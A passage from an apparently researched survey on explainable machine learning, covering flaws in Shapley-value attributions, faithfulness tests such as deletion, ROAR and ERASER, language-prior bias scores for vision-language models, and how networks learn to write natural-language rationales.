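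The reply also fails for models whose outputs are real quantities. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives examples of regression models with the same pattern, including one whose output changes without sudden jumps.

Huang and Marques-Silva analysed two published decision trees to answer the criticism that their examples were contrived. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of the possible inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and for about 17% of those to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. The share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% on five other small classifiers, and none of the seven models was a deep network.

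Another objection, which Huang and Marques-Silva report and reject, is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. They reply that under no sensible reading of Shapley values could a decisive feature get zero while a feature that plays no part gets credit. One of their own cases suggests otherwise. For one patient in the meningitis tree, the absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) was irrelevant but had a value of −0.143, while two relevant features had values of only 0.045. The negative value means that, averaged over what else might be known about the patient, the lack of spots made the predicted class less likely, though the tree predicted it anyway. A doctor might well want to know that, but would be wrong to assume that the feature with the largest absolute value decided the prediction.

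These examples also assume that all inputs are equally likely. If $x_2$ in the small classifier equals 1 only a quarter of the time, the value of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.25, although $x_2$ still outranks it with 0.75. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes calculating the lowest and highest value each feature could have under a range of plausible distributions. A wide gap between the two would be a reason not to trust the ranking.

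### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula. They keep the formula and define

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the small classifier, $x_1$ now receives 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. In general, a feature receives 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

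The corrected scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction, as the missing petechiae did. They also leave out any evidence that does not guarantee the prediction. If fixing a word preserves the prediction for 99% of the ways to fill in the rest of the text, that word alone still has a value of 0.

Checking every possible input is unrealistic for a complex network, so the tool nuSHAP checks for a guarantee only within a sample of inputs, such as the training data. For images and long texts, this creates the same difficulty as conditional removal. If each feature value in the input is unique in the sample, every feature gets equal credit.

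Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, where the model was a convolutional network. They used a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.70 on another small dataset and 0.0 on the digits, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools is too sweeping. The comparison also cannot show which tool is better, because it measures only how far they disagree. In the 2026 talk, Marques-Silva describes nuSHAP as still a prototype.

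### Rankings that change with retraining

Both results so far concern a single fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider retraining the model in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They give a computer-checked proof that if some features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one orders every feature without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up.

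The proof needs only two equally good models that rely on different features. The copied feature from earlier gives such a pair, since $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ make the same predictions on all real data. A faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that always puts $x_1$ first is stable but unfaithful to the second model. Declaring a tie avoids the choice but leaves the ranking incomplete.

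Caraker and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. If a lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, SHAP may rank each feature first in about half the runs. The reason the lender gives a rejected applicant would then depend on a random seed. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them.

The main experiments use gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. Other experiments test neural networks and the attention weights of a language model. The central proof also applies to deep networks whenever retraining can reverse the order of two features. Such reversals are plausible for neighbouring pixels or for words that usually occur together, but someone would have to demonstrate them for each type of network.

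The numerical results are less general. With boosted trees, the feature that the first tree happens to choose gains a lasting advantage. Caraker and colleagues calculate that its attribution is larger than its correlated partner's by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, or about 5 when $\rho=0.9$. A deep network has no sequence of trees, and they expect the imbalance there to depend on the random starting weights. The theorem is also about ranking features by their overall importance to a model, whereas most attributions for text and images explain a single prediction.

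Whether instability matters depends on how the attributions are used. Someone explaining the prediction of one deployed network has no reason to expect the same attributions from a retrained network, because the two may work differently. But instability is a serious problem for someone using attributions to learn about the data or to justify a policy that should outlast the current model.

For the second purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% in their tests. Few organizations could afford to train that many large language models. The average also describes the group of models rather than any one of them. In the copied-feature example, averaging the marginal Shapley values of $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ gives each feature 0.25, as conditional removal does, although each model uses only one feature.

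## Experimental tests of Shapley attributions

Most experimental tests of attributions apply the erasure test described earlier to a whole ranking, removing the highest-ranked parts of the input first. The tester must decide how much to remove, what to put in its place and whether to retrain the network, and these decisions can change which attribution scores best.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) proposed two automatic tests for image attributions. In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. In the insertion test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. A good attribution makes the probability fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second, so it has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion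 curve.

In the first "not good" example, the network gave "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the whole review, 0.80 for "not" alone, 0.10 for "good" alone and 0.50 with both words hidden.

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.90, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "good" first | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.40 |

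Ranking "not" first gets the best score on both tests. A good score shows that removing or adding the top-ranked parts in this way affects the output. It gives little information about the Shapley values themselves, because any other numbers that put the words in the same order would get the same score.

The two tests can also favour different attributions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers the deletion test because it starts close to the real image, whereas the insertion test starts from an arbitrary baseline such as a black square. Sharply focused maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which is how the paper explains why its own method led on deletion and RISE led on insertion.

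*TabSHAP* (2026) applies the deletion test to a language model that reads table rows as text, deleting one field at a time, such as a person's age, and leaving the instructions unchanged. Deleting fields in the order of their Shapley-style scores made the model's confidence drop sharply on income and heart disease data. The baselines were a random order and, where available, the SHAP ranking for a decision-tree model. These are weak baselines because neither describes the language model.

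### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, *ERASER* (2019) introduced a pair of measures that score a selected set of words, $R$. The benchmark calls this set a rationale, although it consists of highlighted words and not free text. To score an attribution, the tester selects its top few words. If $s(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(R\text{ alone}).$$

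High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the selected words. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means that the selected words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Negative comprehensiveness means that the network's confidence in its prediction rose when the selected words were removed. ERASER also averages each measure over selections of different sizes, so the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

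*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network gives "terrible, not funny" a 0.95 probability of being negative. It gives 0.90 to "terrible", 0.85 to "not funny", 0.70 to "not" and 0.60 to "terrible, funny". Selecting "terrible" gives a sufficiency of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10, while selecting "not" gives 0.25 and 0.35. Since lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better, "terrible" ranks first on sufficiency but second on comprehensiveness.

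The same conflict appears with a third measure, infidelity, which tests the numerical values of the attributions. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attributions and the actual change. The second "not good" network, which scores the review at −2, shows how much infidelity depends on the choice of deletions. The table compares the network's Shapley values, −3 for "not" and +1 for "good", with leave-one-out attributions, which record the effect of deleting each word alone.

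| Words deleted | Original score minus new score | Shapley prediction | Leave-one-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| "good" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| both | −2 | −2 | −6 |

When a test deletes one word at a time, leave-one-out is perfect and Shapley values are wrong every time, but the reverse is true when the test deletes both words together.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that testers have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice in which a US lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. One bank has proposed choosing these reasons by their average Shapley contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others open.

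### When the test masks like the explainer

An explainer that replaces image patches with grey squares measures the effect of grey squares, so a test that also uses grey squares gives it an advantage over methods that use gradients or another kind of filling.

Value Zeroing sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect on the output. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) note that it should in theory be unbeatable in deletion and insertion tests that track the prediction's probability, because it measures almost the same thing. Strictly, this holds for removing a single token, since tokens removed together may interact. Huang and Chan's own tests counted how often the predicted label changed, which weakens the advantage, but Value Zeroing still had the best average deletion score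 on a Llama model and the second best on a Mistral model. The same reasoning applies to KernelSHAP when both it and the test delete words. A win over a gradient method may then reflect the shared masking method as well as better attributions.

The masking method can reverse a test's result. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attributions based on attention and gradients, but not SHAP, on seven language models and four English datasets. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. The win rate was the percentage of 50 random selections of the same size that preserved the prediction less well than the top tokens did. For one Llama model on natural language inference, attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, both figures were about 77%, which is much stronger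 evidence for the attribution because the result held under both masking methods.

In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, the selected tokens did worse than random ones under deletion, a failure that raw scores alone would not show. Most of these cases involved gradients that highlighted function words at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between the win rates and agreement with words that people had highlighted, as one would expect if faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties.

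### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tried to separate the loss of evidence from the strangeness of masked images with a procedure called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and calculate attributions for every training and test image.
2. Remove a fixed share of each image, such as the 30% of pixels with the highest attributions.
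3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The tester repeats this for several shares of removed pixels, and several times for each share because training is partly random. A large fall in accuracy is a good score because it shows that the removed pixels held information about the class that the new network could not learn from the remaining pixels.

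A small fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" notes that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The copied feature from earlier is an extreme case. Giving all the credit to $x_1$ is faithful to the model $f=x_1$, but a network retrained without $x_1$ will use the copy and lose no accuracy. ROAR therefore measures what a new network can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original network used.

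On a standard set of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that DeepSHAP performed poorly on ROAR. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, and Integrated Gradients did no better. Four other methods identified pixels whose removal reduced accuracy. However, the researchers suspected that ROAR favored smooth maps, and smoothing one method's map improved its score.

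Song, Cha and Seo (2023) confirmed this suspicion in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred attribution maps without using the image or the network, so the blurring could not add information about how the network worked. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing filter did so in 74. Blurring probably helps because it makes ROAR remove solid regions of the image. On bird photographs, erasing a random rectangle that covered half the image reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 28%, while erasing the same number of scattered random pixels reduced it only to 71%. DeepSHAP's poor result may therefore be partly due to the texture of its maps, and a good ROAR score is not enough to show that an attribution is faithful.

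Masking causes a further problem if the tester fills every removed pixel with the same colour, because a network can learn to recognize the holes, and their shape may reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that a small network could pick out the filled pixels almost perfectly. Its alternative test, ROAD, estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise, which makes the holes harder to detect. Blur still improved ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

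### Keeping the same amount of information

Some deletion tests use only the ranking of the attributions, not their sizes. A newer kind of test for language models rescales the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, then keeps each token with a probability equal to its rescaled attribution and otherwise sets its vector to zero. The sufficiency score is high if the model's output stays close to the original. To measure comprehensiveness, the test instead zeroes each token's vector with that probability, so that highly rated tokens tend to disappear, and the score is high if the output changes a lot.

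Huang and Chan found that attributions score better on this test simply for being large. On film reviews, random attributions kept an average of 80 words, compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients and 8 for Value Zeroing. The random attributions also had a better sufficiency score (0.132, compared with 0.089 and 0.032), presumably because the model still received more of the review.

Their solution is to raise all of a method's attributions $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

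$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

For example, two tokens with attributions of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Taking square roots ($\alpha=0.5$) changes the attributions to 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The tokens stay in the same order, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the input. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

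Huang and Chan tested two decoder-only language models, which generate each token from the tokens before it, on five datasets. When they controlled the amount of information, random attributions had the worst average sufficiency on both models, but beat at least two of the eight real methods on comprehensiveness on each model. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept more than about half of the input. No method led consistently on sufficiency. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness, but they had tuned one of its settings separately for each dataset and model using the same measures.

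The study did not include KernelSHAP or any other estimator of ordinary Shapley values. It is relevant to them mainly because it shows that comparisons of this kind are unfair unless every method keeps the same amount of text. The controlled test still sets token vectors to zero, so its inputs remain unlike anything in the models' training data.

### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Another way to test attributions is to intervene inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something people can name. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to study how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, processes film reviews.

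They first trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from the features. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method to attribute the probes' outputs to the features. They then increased the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

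On the neural probe, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly about which of 116 features mattered most, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The methods agreed much less with the measured effects. The correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural probe. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

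When researchers test many associations, some will look significant by chance, so Xie and Al-Moubayed applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. Six of 15 associations remained significant. These six represent at most four separate findings, because three of them are the same result: the three methods give identical attributions on a linear probe. None remained significant when the researchers repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features. However, the average correlation for SHAP on the linear probe was still 0.26 in those draws, so 20 features may just be too few to detect a modest association.

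The results suggest that agreement between methods should not be treated as evidence of faithfulness. They are weaker evidence against SHAP, because SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions changed GPT-2. The SHAP values were exact for the linear probe, so the mismatch must come partly from differences between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on two kinds of known edit, using 100 pairs of sentences for each. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked the features that changed above other features 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, which makes each one hard to find.

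*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) used planted logical rules to test explanations of small language models that return probabilities instead of text against known answers. When either of two cues was enough for a decision, KernelSHAP recovered their interaction more reliably from log-odds than from probabilities close to 1, but probabilities worked better when the decision required both cues. The better choice of output therefore depended on the rule that the explanation was meant to reveal. On natural text, log-odds had no consistent advantage.

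### Text or image?

The more favourable evidence comes from a broader question: how much does a vision-language model rely on the text, and how much on the image? Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank introduced MM-SHAP in 2023 to answer it. The method calculates Shapley values for all the text tokens and image regions, ignores their signs, and reports the text's share of the total:

$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}|\phi_i|+\sum_{i\in\text{image}}|\phi_i|}.$$

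If two words have Shapley values of 0.3 and −0.1 and two image regions have 0.2 and −0.2, the text share is 50%, because the absolute values sum to 0.4 for both text and image. The calculation does not require the correct answer, so it can reveal that a model largely ignores the image even when it answers correctly. But because the calculation discards signs, it cannot show whether an image corrects the model's assumptions or reinforces them.

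*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* keeps the signs of the Shapley attributions. It studies language prior bias, in which a model answers from what is usually true, such as calling a banana yellow when the picture shows one of another colour. The players are the question's tokens and groups of neighbouring image patches. The explainer removes players with the attention mask but always keeps the answer instructions.

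The value function compares the model's answers with the ones it gives from the text alone:

$$v(S)=\text{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\text{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S).$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$, $p_\varnothing$ and $p_S$ are the model's answer probabilities given only the text, no players and coalition $S$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 from the text alone, 0.5 with no players and 0.2 with the full input. The full coalition then has a value of 0.37 − 1.15 = −0.78. The negative value means the full input moved the model away from its text-only answer. A player with a positive Shapley value pulls the model towards that answer.

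The study combines the average value of the text players, $\bar\phi_T$, and of the image players, $\bar\phi_V$, into a score for language prior bias:

$$\text{LPB}=\bar\phi_T-\big[\ln(1+e^{-\bar\phi_V})-\ln 2\big].$$

The score rises when the words pull the model towards its text-only answer and falls when the image pulls it away.

The researchers tested nine models on a benchmark of images that contradict common sense, where the model has to judge whether a statement about the image is true. They sorted the 7,578 predictions into ten equal groups by score. Accuracy fell from 96% in the group with the lowest scores to 15% in the group with the highest. The rank correlation between the score and correctness was −0.568. The AUROC was 0.835, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one.

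This benchmark suits the score unusually well because the text-only answer is usually wrong. On two sets of more ordinary questions, one model's AUROC was only 0.63 and 0.64. A high score can also be appropriate, as when someone asks what colour people associate with stop signs.

To make the score practical, the researchers trained an explainer, Seq2SHAP, on KernelSHAP estimates. It takes the model's internal state for each token as input and estimates the Shapley values in one pass. An explanation took 0.13 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions, a 187-fold speed-up. The two methods' bias scores correlated at about 0.99. Seq2SHAP therefore reproduces the overall score, which was part of its training objective, but this result doesn't show that it reproduces each token's value equally well.

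The researchers also trained eight models with a penalty for high bias scores. Accuracy on the benchmark averaged 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved. In another experiment, they took 374 questions that one model had answered wrongly and searched for an instruction that would lower the bias score for each. This corrected 30% of the answers, compared with 2% for a fixed neutral instruction. But each question had only two answers, so any changed answer was a correction, and the search did not include questions the model had answered correctly. The training result is more convincing because it covers both questions that models had answered correctly and questions they had answered wrongly.

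### Useful without being faithful for each token

The bias score can find errors even if its values for individual tokens are wrong. It uses only the average for the text and the average for the image, so moving credit from "banana" to "yellow" within the question leaves it unchanged. An AUROC of 0.835 is therefore no evidence that either word has the right value. To save computation, the training experiment treated the whole question as one player and the whole image as the other, which takes only four runs of the model and uses no token values.

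The choice of masking also affects the score less than it might for single tokens. The researchers compared six ways of removing players, including black patches and blurring, on 100 questions. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61, but every alternative ranked the questions much as the attention mask did, with rank correlations of at least 0.95.

The study also checked individual players on 32 questions and found that those that hardly ever changed the value function received Seq2SHAP values about as small as their KernelSHAP values. This is evidence that the estimates approximate Shapley values, but not that the value function captures how the model processes an unmasked question.

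Whether this matters depends on the user's goal. Someone deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones on the relevant kind of question, and can test the score against known answers. Even then, a developer can build a model that misleads explainers of this kind. Someone who wants to know which word misled the model needs evidence about that word. The direct way to get it is to change the word and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for narrow questions.

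## How networks generate natural-language rationales

An attribution can show that "woman" and "person" both mattered to a prediction, but not how the network related them. Camburu and colleagues point out that the network might have learned that a woman is a person or, wrongly, that a person is a woman. A rationale can state the relation. Many networks learn to write rationales from human examples, such as those in the e-SNLI dataset.

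### Learning from human explanations

One e-SNLI item has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the human explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The crowd workers who wrote the explanations saw both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. They also had to include words they had not highlighted, because a good explanation connects the key words. Some workers still used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers detected these automatically and collected new explanations for 11% of the dataset. In a sample of 1,000, the error rate was 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where workers often gave only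 one of several necessary reasons.

Camburu and colleagues trained a network with a shared encoder, which turns the two sentences into a vector of features. A classifier predicts the label from this vector. A decoder receives the same vector and writes the explanation word by word, starting from the label. During training it starts from the correct label, and afterwards from the label that the classifier predicts. If $x$ is the pair of sentences, $y$ the correct label and $e_1,\dots,e_T$ the words of the human explanation, the loss is

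$$\mathcal L=-\alpha\log p(y\mid x)-(1-\alpha)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(e_t\mid e_{<t},\,y,\,x).$$

The label term is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and the explanation term is small when the decoder gives a high probability to each word of the human-written explanation. The weight $\alpha$, set at 0.6, keeps the explanation term, which sums over many words, from outweighing the term for the single label.

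This loss does not measure what the classifier used to make its prediction. Suppose the classifier predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", a word that appears mostly in contradictions in SNLI. If the premise describes a man running, a human annotator will explain that nobody can run and sleep at once. The decoder lowers its loss by writing that explanation and would raise it by describing the shortcut instead. The shared encoder may link the label to the explanation, but the loss does not require it to.

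Networks can often predict the correct label from the hypothesis alone, without using the premise. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on only the hypothesis, the networks got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. A correct explanation is therefore good evidence that the decoder had information about the premise, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on that information.

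Wrong predictions cause a further problem because the human-written explanations cover only correct labels. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026), a study of rationales for chest X-rays, notes that full supervision would require people to explain each model's mistakes, which differ between models.

### The order of prediction and explanation

In this arrangement, called predict-then-explain, the rationale can depend on the predicted label and the shared features but cannot change the label. Training with explanations barely reduced label accuracy, from 84.01% to 83.96%. However, among pairs the network labeled correctly, only 35% of the explanations were correct.

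Explain-then-predict reverses the order by generating the explanation before the label. One network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 50%, or 64% when the explaining network had an attention mechanism. The order may not be the only cause of these changes, since the researchers selected these networks for text quality and the earlier network for label accuracy.

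*NILE* argues that explain-then-predict does not guarantee faithfulness, even though the label depends entirely on the text. Human explanations tend to follow a different pattern for each label, so the predicting network can recognize the label from the form of the text. A classifier that saw only the human explanations got 97% of labels right. The explaining network must therefore work out the label before it can write in the matching style, and the text does not show how it did so.

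An explanation may also make little sense without the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) give an example in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, where the question is what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. Without the question, the network has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" using only the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". On one set of commonsense questions, a model given human rationales and the answer choices was right 69% of the time, and 81% of the time when it was also given the question. On e-SNLI, where workers were told to write self-contained explanations, adding the question improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

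A single network can also generate the label and rationale together as one text. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with T5, an earlier language model, and then had a separate model predict the answer from each rationale. On another version of the commonsense questions, the separate model was right 62% of the time with the joint model's rationales and 53% of the time with rationales from a network that generated only explanations. If the label comes first, the network can use both the label and the internal states it computed while producing the label to generate the rationale.

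That makes a faithful report possible but does not train the network to give one. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that a large network could learn to predict labels and imitate human rationales equally well without using the same information for both. They quote the developers' admission that an earlier T5 system "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

The remaining option is a separate model that explains another network's prediction. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, freeze a classifier of images and text, and pass its internal representation of each input to a small language model. The language model learns to reproduce human explanations, as the e-SNLI decoder does, but its loss has three more terms:

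$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\mathcal L_{\text{swap}}+\mathcal L_{\text{weights}}.$$

These terms involve a copy of the classifier's final layers, which receives a summary of the language model's word scores. The copy must predict the same label as the original, have similar weights, and respond the same way when the researchers replace some internal activations with those from another input. Unlike the e-SNLI loss, these requirements tie the explainer to the classifier. But the copy receives scores for the whole vocabulary instead of the finished sentence, so those scores could contain information about the classifier that is missing from the sentence.

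| Arrangement | What the rationale can draw on | Can it change the answer? | Strictly post-hoc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain with a shared encoder | Predicted label and shared features | No | No |
| Explain, then predict | Input only | Yes, it is the predictor's only evidence | No |
| Label and text together, label first | Input, label and earlier internal states | No | No |
| Separate explainer for a frozen network | Label and any internal states it receives | No | Yes |
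| Chain of thought, then answer | Input and earlier reasoning | Yes, but the answer can bypass it | No |

Only a separate explainer is post-hoc under the strict definition in Camburu's thesis, because training it leaves the predictor unchanged. When the explainer and predictor share an encoder, training the explainer can change the predictions, even though each explanation is generated after the prediction.

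Chain-of-thought reasoning resembles explain-then-predict because the text precedes the answer, but the model still has the question as input when it answers, so the answer may come directly from the question and not depend on the reasoning. The reasoning also does not explain an existing output, since the model has not yet given one. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose generating the reasoning first and then deriving both the answer and a separate explanation from it. The explanation does not depend on the answer, but it can be only as faithful as the reasoning.

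### Rationales for images

The bird system by Hendricks and colleagues is an early predict-then-explain model for images. A recurrent network, which writes one word at a time, receives the image features and the predicted species. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) describes its loss as a combination of two parts, which can be written as

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t},\,I,\,C)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tilde w}\big[R(\tilde w)\big].$$

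Here $I$ is the image, $C$ is the species, and $w_t$ are the words of a human description. The sum rewards resemblance to that description. The reward $R$ is high when a sentence $\tilde w$ sampled from the network mentions features that distinguish the species, and $\lambda$ sets the reward's weight. Neither part depends on which features led to the classification. The human sentences can be ordinary descriptions of the images rather than explanations, according to the XAITK toolkit page *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*.

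In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park and colleagues (2018) collected written explanations for visual question answering (VQA-X) and activity recognition (ACT-X). In activity recognition, telling road biking from mountain biking depends more on the setting than on the bike or helmet. Their model gives an answer, highlights part of the image and writes a justification. They found that training on the written explanations also made the model better at locating the evidence in the image. Park and colleagues call the justification post-hoc, while Camburu classifies the model as self-explanatory.

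SNLI's premises are image captions, so researchers replaced each caption with its photograph to make a visual version of the dataset, e-SNLI-VE. In 2021, the e-ViL benchmark gave researchers a common way to compare rationales on tasks that combine images and text.

Most of these systems paired a task model with a separate text generator. NLX-GPT merged the two in 2022, producing the answer and explanation as one stream of text (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025, *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*). The aim was for both to come from the same reasoning, but the model was still trained to predict the human-written text. In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) extended the approach to a single model for several tasks and added 144,000 explanations of ImageNet categories. In their 2025 paper, they argued that explanations learned this way are unfaithful because they reflect what annotators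 wanted.

### Connecting text to an existing classifier

Sammani and Deligiannis's newer method explains an image classifier without any annotated rationales. The classifier turns an image into a feature vector $f$ and compares it with a weight vector $w_c$ for each class. Every class also has a name, so the 1,000 ImageNet classes provide 1,000 pairs of a text and a vector in the classifier's own space. The researchers encode a phrase such as "an image of a goldfish" with a frozen text encoder, then train a small network $m$ to convert the encoding $s_c$ into the weight vector for goldfish:

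$$\mathcal L=\sum_c\big[1-\cos\big(m(s_c),\,w_c\big)\big].$$

After about ten seconds of training, $m$ can map any phrase into the space of the image features. The cosine between the phrase's vector and $f$ measures how well the phrase matches the image as the classifier represents it. To write a sentence, the method takes likely next words from a frozen language model, scores each continuation by this cosine, and adjusts a learned prefix to make the highest-scoring ones more likely.

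In one example, the classifier labelled a leatherback turtle as a volcano, and the explanation included "a bright red glow". An e-SNLI-style dataset would have no human explanation for that mistake. Rio-Torto and colleagues question whether the mapping would still work with far fewer classes, since each class supplies only one training pair.

The evidence that this method is more faithful than supervised training is weak. It generates several sentences for each image and uses CLIP, a separate model that scores how well text matches an image, to choose among them. The method beat supervised models on CLIP's score, but this is expected because it used the same model to choose its sentences. Another test uses the classifier itself, comparing its features for the original image with those for a new image generated from the explanation. On one standard convolutional network, the similarity was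 0.708, compared with 0.703 to 0.710 for the supervised models. On DINOv2, a transformer, it was 0.314, compared with 0.354 to 0.362.

A text can also match the features while describing something that doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose a photograph of a brambling, a small bird, has features $f=(3,4)$, where 3 represents orange plumage and 4 represents seeds on the ground. If the logit for "brambling" equals the plumage number, the seeds have no effect on it. Yet a text vector for "seeds", (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.8 with $f$, while one for "orange plumage", (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.6. A method that chooses the text most similar to the features would therefore cite the seeds.

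Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, measure a text's effect on the logit instead. Their method, FaithTrace, learns a linear mapping from the classifier's features to CLIP's space, where it can compare them with text. For each candidate phrase $t$, it finds the direction $\hat v_t$ in which a small change to the features would increase their similarity to the phrase fastest. The phrase's influence on class $c$ is the slope of that class's logit $g_c$ in this direction:

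$$I_c(t)=\nabla_f\,g_c(f)\cdot\hat v_t.$$

If the two spaces in the example are the same, "orange plumage" has an influence of +0.8 and "seeds" has −0.8. The influence of "seeds" is negative because turning the feature vector towards seeds reduces its plumage component.

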